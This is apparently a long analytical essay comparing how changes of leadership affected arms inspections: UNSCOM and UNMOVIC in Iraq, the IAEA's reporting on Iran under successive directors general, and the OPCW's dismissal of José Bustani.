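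The next crisis concerned eight "presidential sites", large compounds that Iraq did not want inspectors to enter at all. In February 1998 the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and signed a memorandum that let inspectors in if diplomats accompanied them. His survey team had done the preparatory work without UNSCOM, and Duelfer was shaken to hear Annan call UNSCOM's people "cowboys" in a briefing to the Council. Duelfer wrote a letter of resignation but stayed.

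He then led the technical team that visited the palaces. Iraq had had weeks to prepare, and nobody found any weapons. Duelfer tried to make the visits a precedent by drafting a joint statement in which the sites' newly mapped boundaries would serve for "subsequent inspection activities". His Iraqi counterpart refused to sign anything implying that the inspectors would return. Iraq had allowed a visit without conceding a right of access. Duelfer reported this to the Council, most of whose members did not want to hear it.

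In August 1998 Aziz demanded that Butler declare Iraq disarmed. Butler said he could not, and Iraq stopped all inspections except monitoring at sites that UNSCOM already visited. At the end of October it stopped working with UNSCOM altogether. The Council unanimously condemned Iraq both times, but Duelfer told Sutterlin that by then the Iraqis treated its resolutions as something they could ignore.

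After inspections briefly resumed, Butler reported in mid-December that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left on 16 December, and US and British forces bombed Iraq for four days. Butler told Scoblic (1999), in *The Lessons and Legacy of UNSCOM*, that he was sitting in the Council when the attack began and had not known what the decision would be. Iraq never let UNSCOM return. Butler left in June 1999, and the commission was dissolved that December.

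### Seconded staff and the intelligence dispute

UNSCOM had no money from the regular UN budget and depended on inspectors lent by their own governments. Many came from armed forces or intelligence services since, as Butler pointed out, people who understand ballistic missiles do not come from the public health ministry. The inspectors signed contracts promising to take no instructions from their governments and to disclose nothing without permission. Duelfer and Butler both accepted that many of them still told their governments what they had learned.

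Governments also gave UNSCOM intelligence directly. Ekeus set up a unit to receive it, and in 1997 he counted the growing flow of intelligence among his greatest successes. The United States supplied the U-2 flights without charge. Israeli experts had been sharing what they knew since 1994. In Bahrain, officials from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran an office called Gateway that offered inspectors briefings, maps and secure rooms. UNSCOM did not control Gateway, and each team leader decided how much to use it.

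The dispute became public after Ritter resigned in 1998. He first accused Washington of holding back inspections, and later alleged that US agencies had used UNSCOM as cover for spying. The most damaging version of the charge was that American specialists who gave UNSCOM technical help had also eavesdropped on Saddam's government for purposes unrelated to disarmament. Butler told Scoblic that someone might have added a circuit to monitor extra traffic, and that people had argued this credibly. He said he did not know whether it had happened and would have refused permission.

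Butler also said that UNSCOM used less help from national intelligence services in 1998, when he began turning proposals down, than in 1996 and 1997. If that is true, the practices that discredited UNSCOM under him were largely ones he had inherited. Duelfer's account supports the claim that Butler inherited these practices, but not necessarily that he reduced them. Duelfer acknowledged that UNSCOM itself had collected information from "the non-visual part of the spectrum" to see how Iraq reacted to inspections. He saw no difference in principle between this and aerial photography, but the Council did.

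Putting inspectors on the United Nations payroll would have removed one source of suspicion, and Hatt recommended that inspection bodies pay their own staff. Duelfer thought this might make discipline harder. If a seconded inspector leaked information, Duelfer could telephone the inspector's government and have them home in two days, but dismissing someone the UN had hired was nearly impossible. Kamel had told Ekeus that Iraq was paying one of UNSCOM's translators, and Duelfer later confirmed that another person on the UN payroll was selling information to Iraq. He could only move such people away from sensitive work.

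### How much the change of chairman mattered

Some of Butler's critics wanted UNSCOM to succeed. Hatt wrote that under its later leadership the commission sometimes seemed to be trying to solve all of Iraq's problems, not just its weapons. He also thought that different leaders might have managed its last months better. Duelfer found Ekeus much more attentive than Butler to keeping governments' support. Ritter told The Nation, for *Iraq*, its review of Butler's memoir, that Ekeus, unlike Butler, could say no to the United States.

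According to the reviewer, Butler might have felt beholden because Australia's government, which disliked him, agreed to pay his salary only after Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, pressed it to. The reviewer also describes him as truculent with allies as well as with Iraqis, but concedes that he was almost certainly right when he reported that Iraq was lying, and that Ekeus had reported the same.

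Butler thought it absurd to suggest that Washington controlled him. In the 1980s a senior US official had called him "Red Richard" because he supported a ban on nuclear tests. He told Frontline that he had cancelled some of Ritter's inspections because they would not have worked and would have done political harm. That account is hard to reconcile with his reputation for provoking Iraq at every opportunity. He admitted to Scoblic that he may have been at fault for telling the Council the truth too plainly, when vaguer language would have given its members a way out.

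The most important difference between the two chairmen is probably that Ekeus wrote a vague report in June 1995 that allowed everyone to carry on, while Butler refused when Aziz asked him for something similar in August 1998. This does not show that Ekeus would have agreed on a wording in 1998 and kept the inspectors in Iraq. The 1995 deal had gone badly wrong within two months, and Ekeus responded by starting the inspections that Iraq resented most. Aziz was also asking for much more in 1998 than a favourable report on two of Iraq's programmes. He wanted a declaration that Iraq had disarmed.

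Much of the trouble began before Butler took over. France arranged for Ekeus to brief the Council monthly from about March 1995, which Duelfer saw as a way to pressure UNSCOM as well as Iraq. Council members increasingly asked UNSCOM to prove that Iraq still had weapons, though Resolution 687 had put the burden of proof on Iraq. France, Russia and China had commercial reasons to want sanctions lifted, and they were uneasy about American power. Shortly before Ekeus left, an Iraqi grappled with the pilot of a UN aircraft to prevent observation of material being removed from a site.

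Iraq also had less and less to gain from a good report. In spring 1997 Albright made clear in a speech at Georgetown University that sanctions would stay. Ekeus told UNA-UK that Aziz then warned him that Saddam could have little interest in cooperating if the United States insisted on removing him anyway. Butler, however, told Frontline that Washington had since joined the rest of the Council in promising to lift the oil embargo if Iraq disarmed. The Iraqis evidently gave more weight to Albright's speech than to that promise.

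Such statements could matter more than the choice of chairman, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose ending the embargo is worth 100 points to Iraq. If Iraq cooperates, a lenient chairman has an 80 per cent chance of reporting that it has disarmed, and a strict one has a 40 per cent chance. The Council then has some chance of acting on the report.

| Chance that the Council acts on a favourable report | Expected gain with a lenient chairman | Expected gain with a strict chairman |
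|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 20 |
| 5% | 4 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. Replacing the lenient chairman with the strict one halves Iraq's incentive. A US threat to veto can remove nearly all of it, and after that it hardly matters who the chairman is. Sanctions relief was also becoming less valuable to Iraq, because from December 1996 the United Nations let it sell some oil to pay for food and other approved purchases. In February 1998 the Council raised the limit to about $5.3 billion every six months. Duelfer had the impression that in August 1998 Iraq gave up on paragraph 22 and decided to let sanctions erode instead.

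Annan and Albright also took office in 1997, in January, before Butler became chairman. Annan's predecessor had kept well away from the inspections, and Duelfer considered this a great help because it forced Iraq to deal with UNSCOM. When Annan negotiated over the palaces, he treated Iraq and UNSCOM more like two parties to a dispute. The effects of three appointments in one year are hard to separate, and the change of secretary-general may have done UNSCOM as much harm as the change of chairman.

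The witnesses have reputations to protect. Ekeus told Scoblic and Rice (2000), in *Shifting Priorities*, that UNSCOM failed only because of politics in the Council, which reflects well on both chairmen. He also said in that interview that UNSCOM had not been completely successful. Years later he told UNA-UK that by 1998 "we were certain" that Iraq's prohibited weapons capabilities were gone, which is hard to reconcile with what he said in 1997 and 2000.

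In March 1999 a panel of experts gave the Council a more measured assessment, which the Congressional Research Service reprinted. UNSCOM had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles and had overseen or certified the disposal of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. It could not account for 550 shells filled with mustard agent, and it had never accepted Iraq's declaration on biological weapons as complete. The panel concluded that most of the prohibited programmes had been eliminated. It also said the investigation might have reached an impasse, and accepted that how much uncertainty to tolerate was a policy decision.

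No chairman could have closed those gaps without Iraqi records or witnesses, and Iraq had stopped providing either in any useful way. Butler's appointment probably made the end more bitter and may have hastened it, but there is little reason to think Ekeus would have kept the inspectors in Iraq for many more years if he had stayed.

### What Resolution 1284 changed

The Council took a year to agree on a replacement for UNSCOM. The Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000* records that Ekeus considered dissolving UNSCOM a blunder and blamed the British government for forcing it through despite American doubts. Resolution 1284 of 17 December 1999 created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Eleven members voted in favour, and China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. UNMOVIC kept UNSCOM's legal rights and took over its archives, but it was designed to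 give the executive chairman less freedom to act.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Many on loan from governments | Employed directly by the United Nations |
| Advice to the chairman | Commissioners who met from time to time | A College of Commissioners to advise on major policy decisions and on written reports |
| What Iraq still had to do | Largely for the chairman to judge | Key remaining tasks, listed in a work programme that the Council had to approve |
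| Reward for Iraq | An end to the oil embargo | Suspension of sanctions after 120 days of cooperation |

Some of the differences were smaller than they look. UNSCOM's staff had the same contractual obligations as other UN field staff, and Ekeus told Scoblic and Rice that the two bodies were formally alike. He expected the real change to be political. Resolution 687 had been based on the assumption that Iraq was hiding something. Resolution 1284 emphasised monitoring and did not contain the words "elimination" or "destruction". Monitoring had rarely led to confrontation, because inspectors went back to places they already knew. Searches had caused nearly all the trouble. A chairman who avoided searches would face less trouble but could easily give the false impression that all was well.

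The list of tasks addressed a fair complaint from China's representative, who had said that Iraq needed to be able to "see the light at the end of the tunnel", according to the Arms Control Association. As chairman, Ekeus had resisted such lists. He argued that an investigation turns up new facts, so nobody can say at the start exactly what remains to be done. A fixed list would have protected Iraq from a chairman who kept finding new questions, but it could also have shielded from inspection anything its drafters did not know about.

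The Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284* (1999) points out that the resolution did not define "key remaining disarmament tasks" or what it meant for Iraq to have "cooperated in all respects". The chairman still had to judge cooperation, but the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999) required him to base that judgement partly on progress with the tasks. The resolution therefore moved some discretion from the chairman to the Council, which had been unable to agree on Iraq for two years.

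In January 2000 Annan nominated Ekeus to run UNMOVIC, although Ekeus had asked him not to. The United States strongly supported the nomination, but the Council did not approve it. Ekeus could see the case against his appointment, since the Council had just created a new organisation and some members saw no reason to put an UNSCOM veteran in charge. Ekeus was more tactful than Butler, so his rejection is evidence against blaming UNSCOM's fall on Butler's manners. Council members seem to have objected to what UNSCOM had done under both men.

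Annan had considered 25 or 30 candidates. According to Ekeus, only one had been proposed by his own government, which is unheard of for a senior UN post. The Council settled on Blix, who had run the IAEA until November 1997 and so knew Iraq without having worked for UNSCOM.

### Blix's inspections

Blix took up the post on 1 March 2000 but could not send anyone to Iraq for 32 months because Iraq rejected Resolution 1284. Ekeus thought one reason for the rejection was that the resolution offered only to suspend sanctions, so the government could not plan ahead. Blix spent those months recruiting and training a team. According to the Washington Institute, he resisted Council members who wanted to please Iraq by keeping experienced weapons specialists off the team.

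Iraq dropped its refusal to admit inspectors in September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. Its foreign minister, Naji Sabri, wrote to Annan on 16 September that the inspectors could return without conditions. In November Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to comply and demanded immediate access to any place and private interviews with any official. Within a week Iraq replied that it was ready to receive the inspectors, and they resumed work that month. Blix had been chairman throughout the refusal. He was less abrasive than Butler, led a less American team and worked under rules friendlier to Iraq, but Iraq admitted his inspectors only when it faced the prospect of war.

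In March 2003 Blix reported that Iraq had accelerated its cooperation and that his inspectors needed more time to verify its compliance. Ekeus and two Americans, one a retired general, were promoting a different plan to continue inspections backed by military force. They presented it at the White House. Just over a week later the United States and its allies invaded.

### The four tests

Resolution 687 passed the first test because it stayed in force under all three chairmen, and Resolution 1284 kept it as the standard that Iraq had to meet. Iraq had no exit clause to use, since the Security Council had imposed the obligations and only the Council could lift them, so it stopped giving inspectors access.

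Access did not closely follow the changes of chairman. Iraq restricted it under Ekeus in 1996, ended it under Butler in 1998, and refused and later restored it under Blix. Reporting was steadier, with all three men continuing to send the Council their findings. The clearest lapse came in June 1995, when Ekeus, the chairman with the best relations with all sides, softened his report. A chief monitor who is on good terms with both the host and the governing body may be more tempted to shade a report than one who has already fallen out with them.

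The parties stopped accepting the inspectors' findings before the inspectors lost access. By 1998 some Council members wanted to declare Iraq disarmed, although UNSCOM's reports did not support that. In 2003 Blix's reports were becoming more favourable to Iraq, but the United States and Britain would not wait for him to finish.

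## The IAEA and Iran: one safeguards agreement under successive directors general

Inspectors in Iran work for the IAEA, a permanent body, whereas those in Iraq worked for commissions that the Security Council had created for that country alone. The IAEA works in Iran under a safeguards agreement, a treaty that gives the agency the right to check a state's nuclear material. Iran's agreement took effect on 15 May 1974, under the Shah, and the Islamic Republic kept it after the 1979 revolution.

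The IAEA has had five directors general since then. The latest three are Mohamed ElBaradei of Egypt, who took over from Hans Blix in 1997, Yukiya Amano of Japan, from 2009, and Rafael Grossi of Argentina, from December 2019. All three had to report on whether Iran had secretly worked on a nuclear weapon and whether it had declared all its nuclear material. Because they worked from the same treaty, the differences between them help to show what a director general's discretion adds.

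### What the agreement settles and what it leaves open

Iran must declare its nuclear material and the places that hold it. Inspectors then check the declaration with some simple bookkeeping for each plant:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150. It should have 1,050 left, but inspectors measure 1,046. If the combined measurement error has a standard deviation of 3 kilograms, a gap of at least 4 kilograms in either direction would arise by chance about 18 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 1 kilogram, the chance is below one in 10,000. Someone at the agency has to estimate that error, and for old experiments with poor records the estimate is partly a matter of opinion.

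Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories search for microscopic particles of uranium. The particles can reveal undeclared work or enrichment beyond the declared level. In the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011), Amano relied partly on such samples to conclude that two enrichment plants at Natanz had operated as Iran declared.

The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates, as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Iran's stock of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains some 264 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times that amount. This fits Grossi's warning, repeated in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), that the stock could yield as many as ten bombs.

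Since 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, has repeatedly confirmed that inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. The ordinary agreement gives them limited means of finding undeclared sites. An additional protocol gives them more. Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it, though it applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and again for some years under the 2015 nuclear deal.

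Another dispute concerns when Iran must report a new plant. The older rule required notice 180 days before nuclear material arrived. An opinion piece in PBS (2011) argued that Iran fully complied with this rule when it announced the Natanz plant in February 2003. That month Iran accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, which requires it to report a plant as soon as it decides to build one. Iran stopped applying the stricter rule in 2007, but the agency has maintained under all three directors general that Iran cannot drop it unilaterally.

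Only the Board can find a state in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. The director general decides which questions to press, which answers are credible, how much of the evidence to present and when to describe an issue as no longer outstanding.

### ElBaradei's work plan

By 2007 the agency had established that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material in experiments going back to the late 1970s and early 1980s. The Board had reported Iran to the Security Council, which had imposed sanctions. ElBaradei then negotiated a work plan to settle the remaining questions. The plan grew out of his talks with Ali Larijani, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, according to the text the IAEA (2007) circulated that August. According to ElBaradei's report to the Board (IAEA, 2007), his deputy for safeguards led the detailed negotiations.

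By February 2008 the agency had classed six issues as closed, completed or no longer outstanding. The hardest issue, which ElBaradei's staff called the "alleged studies", remained. It arose from a collection of documents that a member state had provided and that the agency had learned of in 2005. The collection, which eventually ran to more than a thousand pages, described work on uranium salts, tests of high explosives and the redesign of a missile's nose section to carry a new payload. In early 2008 ElBaradei's staff showed Iran some of this material. Iran replied with a 117-page paper that accepted some of the names and places but dismissed the allegations as forgery. From August 2008 it refused to discuss the subject substantively.

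The work plan produced some new evidence, mostly Iran's own explanations. Pakistan also confirmed that it had an identical copy of a document found in Iran on making uranium metal and shaping it into hemispheres. But ElBaradei's main innovation was to replace an open-ended investigation with a finite list of questions, which Ekeus had refused to do in Iraq.

Critics thought ElBaradei had given away too much. Albright and Shire (2007), in *A Flawed IAEA-Iran Agreement on Resolving Outstanding Issues*, called the plan flawed in important ways and urged Board members to seek clarification from both sides. The US government already considered him too soft on Iran and had tried to prevent his third term in 2005. ElBaradei defended the plan as the first of its kind that Iran had accepted. According to *UN nuclear watchdog chief welcomes Iran's agreement to address outstanding issues* (2007), he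 also repeated his call for a "double time-out", in which Iran would pause enrichment and other governments would pause sanctions. This was a diplomatic proposal that no inspection result could support or refute, so his critics had a reasonable point about his role, even if he was right about the policy.

In May 2011 Iran told ElBaradei's successor, Amano, that it would take further questions only after the agency had declared the work plan fully implemented and returned to routine inspections. Amano replied that he could do neither, given the concerns about weapons work. Iran treated ElBaradei's list as a promise by the agency, while Amano focused on the evidence Iran had not yet answered.

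### Amano's 2011 annex

In November 2011 Amano attached a detailed annex on "possible military dimensions" to his regular report. He concluded that Iran had carried out activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device, that these took place under a structured programme until the end of 2003, and that some might still be going on. He judged the supporting information credible overall.

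The core of the evidence was the document collection that the agency had known about since 2005. The newer material came from more than ten member states, satellite images and interviews, including one with a leading figure in the smuggling network that had supplied Iran. Some of it concerned activities that the earlier documents did not cover.

The presentation had changed more. Amano brought the evidence together, sorted it by the steps needed to build a weapon and stated how far he believed it. The Washington Institute contrasted the fourteen-page annex with earlier reports, which it said had dealt with the weapons concerns in a few sentences. This overstates the difference, since Amano's footnotes cite twelve paragraphs and an annex on the subject in one of ElBaradei's 2008 reports.

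Critics accused Amano of serving Washington. A US diplomatic cable from October 2009, which WikiLeaks released the following year, described him as firmly on the American side on major decisions, including Iran. The PBS piece instead criticized his report for repeatedly using the word "alleged" for the matters he found worrying. Amano answered in the report itself by describing how his staff had tested the documents and questioned the government that supplied them. Outsiders could not repeat those tests because the documents were secret.

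The annex did not get inspectors into more places. The Board responded by calling for more intensive dialogue, but ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 achieved nothing concrete. Hassan Rouhani became Iran's president that August, and in November Iran and the agency signed a framework for cooperation. Amano was still director general, so the new Iranian government and the parallel negotiations with the United States and other powers explain the change much better than the IAEA's leadership does.

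### Amano's final assessment

On 14 July 2015, the day Iran and six powers concluded the nuclear deal, Amano and the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation signed a "road-map" under which Iran would answer all the questions from the 2011 annex and Amano would give the Board a final assessment by 15 December. He delivered it on 2 December as the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015).

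Its main conclusion was close to that of 2011. Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003, and some activities had taken place after that. But Amano added that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills. He had no credible indications of weapons-related activities after 2009, whereas in 2011 he had written that some might be continuing.

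Some of this rested on new evidence. Inspectors visited two workshops described in the alleged studies and found that they matched the descriptions. Iran showed the inspectors a video of detonator tests. It also listed accidents that it said had led it to develop safer detonators, but the first five did not fit the dates or the detonator programme. The agency now had less confidence in one of its indications of work on neutron sources, which help start a nuclear explosion.

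The agency had received no additional information on procurement, preparations for a nuclear test or the system for arming and firing a warhead. At Parchin, a military complex where the agency suspected explosive tests, Iran had spent years demolishing buildings and scraping the ground. Amano visited in September 2015 and found a recently refurbished building, but not the test chamber he was looking for. Iran said it had always stored chemicals for explosives there, but the samples did not support that, and satellite images suggested that a large cylinder had been at the site in 2000. Amano wrote that Iran's alterations had seriously undermined verification.

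Amano did not accept all of Iran's explanations, but he produced an assessment by the agreed date, which the parties to the deal badly wanted. He called it "factual, technically sound and balanced", according to the IAEA. The Board then closed its consideration of the matter. Anyone who thought Amano was serving Washington in 2011 could have said the same in 2015, when Washington wanted the matter closed. But his tone had changed considerably while he remained director general, so a difference in tone between two directors general is weak evidence that the change of director general caused it.

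### Five months without a permanent director general

Amano died in office in July 2019. The Board made Cornel Feruta, a Romanian diplomat who had been his chief coordinator, acting director general until Grossi took over in December. The gap came at an awkward time because the United States had left the nuclear deal the year before and Iran was beginning to exceed the deal's limits.

The agency had also begun a new investigation, which went back to 2018 according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024). In 2019 the agency questioned Iran about possible undeclared material (IAEA, 2025), and inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site near Tehran, while Amano was alive. In November 2019 Feruta reported to the Board that the agency had found man-made uranium particles at a place Iran had not declared, though as an acting head with no prospect of a long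 term he might have left the news for his successor.

Routine inspections continued as well. Massimo Aparo ran the safeguards department under Amano, Feruta and then Grossi. This is good evidence that inspections, laboratory work and even unwelcome reports can continue for some months without a permanent head, but weaker evidence that the agency can resolve a dispute over access without one. When Iran refused to let inspectors into two more sites in early 2020, it took a Board resolution and a visit by Grossi to Tehran that August to get them in. Feruta might have managed the same, but he did not face such a refusal.

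### Grossi and the finding of June 2025

Amano had issued his 2011 annex on his own initiative, but the Board ordered Grossi's most important report. In November 2024 it asked him for a comprehensive assessment of the possible presence or use of undeclared material, covering both "past and present outstanding issues", as he noted at the start of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). He delivered the assessment on 31 May 2025.

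In his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of 9 June, Grossi said inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. He said Iran had either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not technically credible, and had tried to clean up the sites. He concluded that the three sites had been part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of its activities had used undeclared material.

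Amano had already used the phrase "structured programme" in 2011, but the finding about undeclared material was new. In 2015 Amano had found no sign of an undeclared system for processing nuclear material beyond what Iran had belatedly admitted. Grossi's staff now believed that Varamin had been a secret pilot plant for converting uranium.

*Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025) lists the other new details. The agency had concluded that Iran carried out four explosive tests of full-scale implosion systems at Marivan in 2003, and that it later stored equipment or material from the programme at Turquzabad. For the first time, the agency connected all four sites it had been investigating. It also had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions that inspectors intended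 to ask. Albright and colleagues wanted the Board to send the case to the Security Council, but still thought the report fell short of a full account of the weapons programme.

Findings about the same events can change, as they did for uranium from the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory in Tehran, where Iran experimented with making uranium metal in the 1990s.

| Year | Director general | What the agency reported about the laboratory's uranium |
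|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Amano | Inspectors measured 19.8 kg less than the 270.7 kg Iran had declared |
| 2015 | Amano | The discrepancy was within the uncertainties of measurement and accounting |
| 2025 | Grossi | Some of the material was still unaccounted for |

The first gap was about 7 per cent of the declared amount. Amano's staff re-evaluated it in 2014, so the first change in the assessment happened under one director general. By 2025 the agency had come to think that metal from the laboratory had gone into neutron sources at another site, Lavisan-Shian, and that particles at Turquzabad matched the signature of the laboratory's uranium. Iran denied that anything had ever been missing. Grossi's staff may also have been less willing to give Iran the benefit of the doubt, but the new evidence alone could explain the second change.

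On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, in a resolution published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted material to weapons, and that Grossi's inability to give assurance about the programme raised questions for the Security Council. Grossi's wording thus became one of the legal grounds for a decision. Amano had written almost the same thing in 2011, that he could not conclude that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, but the Board had then asked for more dialogue. The wording had changed less than what the Board's majority wanted to do with it.

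Nineteen members voted for the resolution, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, and 11 abstained. The Board did not report Iran to the Security Council until September 2026, when 23 members voted in favour.

### Iran's complaint against Grossi

Before the June vote, Iran had accused Grossi in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) of exceeding his mandate for the benefit of certain states.

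Iran's best legal argument was that the Board had closed the old issues in 2015 and Grossi had no right to reopen them. But closing an agenda item does not release a state from its duty to declare nuclear material, and inspectors found the particles only in 2019 and 2020. The new inquiry also began under Amano, who had written the final assessment, so Iran cannot fairly attribute the reopening to Grossi. Iran also complained that Grossi had written about four sites when only two were still outstanding, but the Board's instructions covered past issues as well as present ones.

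Iran's objection about sources is harder to dismiss. It said the report rested on documents from Israel, its enemy, and that the agency had published some of the allegations without first raising them with Iran. The agency found the particles in its own samples, so that evidence does not depend on Israel's honesty, although Iran blamed sabotage for the particles. But samples taken seventeen years later could hardly confirm the accounts of explosive tests in 2003, so readers have to trust the agency's judgement of documents they cannot see.

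Iran also pointed to the number of inspections it accepted. In 2024 the agency carried out 682 inspections in the 32 countries with safeguards agreements but no additional protocol in force, and 493 of them were in Iran. The agency had also concluded that Iran's declared material remained in peaceful use. Both points are compatible with Grossi's findings, which mostly concerned material that Iran had not declared.

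Soldier of the Pen (2025), a blog by a long-time staff member and consultant of the agency's safeguards department, called the charge of politicisation unjustified but conceded that some of Iran's points "ring true". The Board sided with Grossi and commended his impartiality in the resolution. This commendation provides little independent evidence, because the governments that wrote the resolution were the ones Iran accused him of serving.

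Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote. The National reported that Iran then accused Grossi of giving Israel an excuse. He had said repeatedly that he could not be sure the programme was entirely peaceful. However, he had also reported no credible indications of a current undeclared, structured programme in Iran, which gave little support for urgent military action. A chief monitor cannot prevent governments from quoting a report selectively, but withholding a finding because someone might misuse it would have been a more serious failure.

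### A candidate for secretary-general

In 2026 Grossi ran to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general while still leading the IAEA. The Security Council has to recommend a candidate, and any of its five permanent members can veto one. Those five also sit on the IAEA's Board and disagree about Iran, so Grossi was reporting on Iran to governments that could block his candidacy.

Iran objected early to Rafael Grossi's candidacy for UN secretary-general. In December 2025 its UN ambassador said that anyone who had stayed silent about the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites was unfit for the post, according to ILNA's *Iran dismisses Rafael Grossi as unfit for UN chief role*. In his pitch for the job, Grossi cited his trips to Tehran and his mediation between Russia and Ukraine as proof that he could deal with governments at war.

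The sharpest dispute was over Grossi's proposal in November 2026 to make Alexei Ferapontov, a deputy head of Russia's nuclear and industrial safety regulator, one of his deputy directors general. Ukraine had imposed sanctions on Ferapontov over Russia's efforts to legitimise its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. La Nación's *Polémica en plena carrera por la ONU* (2026) reported that Ukraine's foreign minister linked the nomination to Grossi's candidacy and demanded that he withdraw it. Greenpeace warned the Board that the appointment would seriously damage the agency's independence. Grossi replied that staffing was a matter for the director general, and that he was appointing a technically qualified professional who happened to be Russian.

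Nobody has shown that he was trying to buy Russia's vote, and Russians had served as deputy directors general before, including one appointed under Amano in 2015. If he was, it did not visibly work. He had nine supporters on the Council in early November. In the next poll, two days after the dispute became public, he had eight, and three permanent members opposed him, according to the Cyprus Mail. In the tenth poll, on 30 November, he had seven, again with three permanent members opposed. WPXI's *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* reported that the Council had not chosen anyone by early December, with Guterres due to leave on the 31st.

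His reports on Iran show no obvious softening either. On 27 October he told the Security Council that Iran was legally obliged to give access, at a session whose agenda Russia and China had voted against (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026). But that position also suited the United States, Britain and France, so it cannot prove that he ignored his own interests. His candidacy is a problem because any report he wrote would have pleased some of the veto holders. Requiring a director general to step down before seeking another post would remove the suspicion, and the months under Feruta suggest that the agency could cope with the gap.

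### What limits a change at the top

The agreement passes the first of the four tests because its text has survived every change of director general and a revolution. Iran has stopped applying modified Code 3.1 and the additional protocol, but it has never renounced the agreement itself.

The IAEA's access in Iran has varied a great deal, though mostly for reasons other than changes of director general. ElBaradei was director general both when Iran began applying the additional protocol in 2003 and when it stopped in 2006. Amano was in office for both the deadlock of 2012 and the cooperation of 2015. Under Grossi, the agency lost most of its access after the attacks of June 2025, and by October 2026 its inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant.

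Reporting does best on the third test, since all three directors general and the acting head sent the Board findings that Iran disliked. Acceptance does worst, since the Board's majority relied on Grossi's findings, but Iran rejected them and Russia and China voted against acting on them. A different director general might have worded the 2025 report more gently, but Iran had called the documents forged even under ElBaradei, whom Washington thought too lenient.

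The appointment rules limit who can get the job. A candidate needs two-thirds of the Board and the approval of the General Conference, where all member states sit, for a renewable four-year term. The IAEA has had only six directors general since 1957, and the last three knew the agency well before taking office. ElBaradei had worked for Blix, Amano had chaired the Board as Japan's ambassador, and Grossi had been Amano's chief of cabinet. The Board can also order a report, as it did in 2024, or decline to act on one.

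The director general oversees a large permanent staff. At the end of 2024, the divisions that cover Iran employed 274 inspectors, 125 of them in an office that deals only with Iran. Unlike UNSCOM's seconded staff, they work for the agency, but the safeguards agreement lets Iran reject individual inspectors. Iran has rejected experienced ones, in some cases in response to European governments' moves on the Board. Grossi complained that this undermined the agency's ability to do its work. Iran replied that it had a sovereign right to reject inspectors and that plenty remained. The staffing figures support Iran's second point, but an inspector who has visited the same enrichment plant for ten years notices things that a newcomer would miss.

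## The chemical weapons inspectorate: a dismissed director-general and a fallen government

Two events in the history of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) are easier to interpret than the changes of director-general at the IAEA. In April 2002, OPCW member states dismissed the organisation's director-general, José Bustani, in the middle of his term, while the treaty and most of the governments under inspection stayed the same. In December 2024, a Syrian government that had hidden part of its chemical weapons programme from the OPCW fell, while the OPCW's director-general stayed in office.

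### The treaty and its inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in April 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires any member that has them to declare and destroy them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verify the destruction and also visit commercial chemical plants. The OPCW's governing bodies are a Conference of all member states and an Executive Council of 41 of them. The Conference appoints the director-general on the Council's recommendation for a four-year term, renewable once.

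A detailed verification annex settles much that UNSCOM's chairman had to decide for himself. Its deadlines required states to destroy 20 per cent of their most dangerous chemical weapons by April 2002 and all of them by April 2007, with extensions of up to five years. The director-general also has less freedom than Ekeus or Butler had to search for hidden weapons. As the Washington think tank FDD (2021) explained, the OPCW's staff verify what a state has declared, but only another member state can demand an inspection of a suspect site.

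### The American case against Bustani

Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first director-general. In May 2000, a year early and with American support, the Conference reappointed him by acclamation for a second term ending in May 2005. In late January 2002 the United States began trying to remove him. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger 2002) reports that Washington and four allies first asked Brazil to arrange his removal quietly. A US official said the last straw was Bustani's attempt to get rid of his Australian deputy, John Gee.

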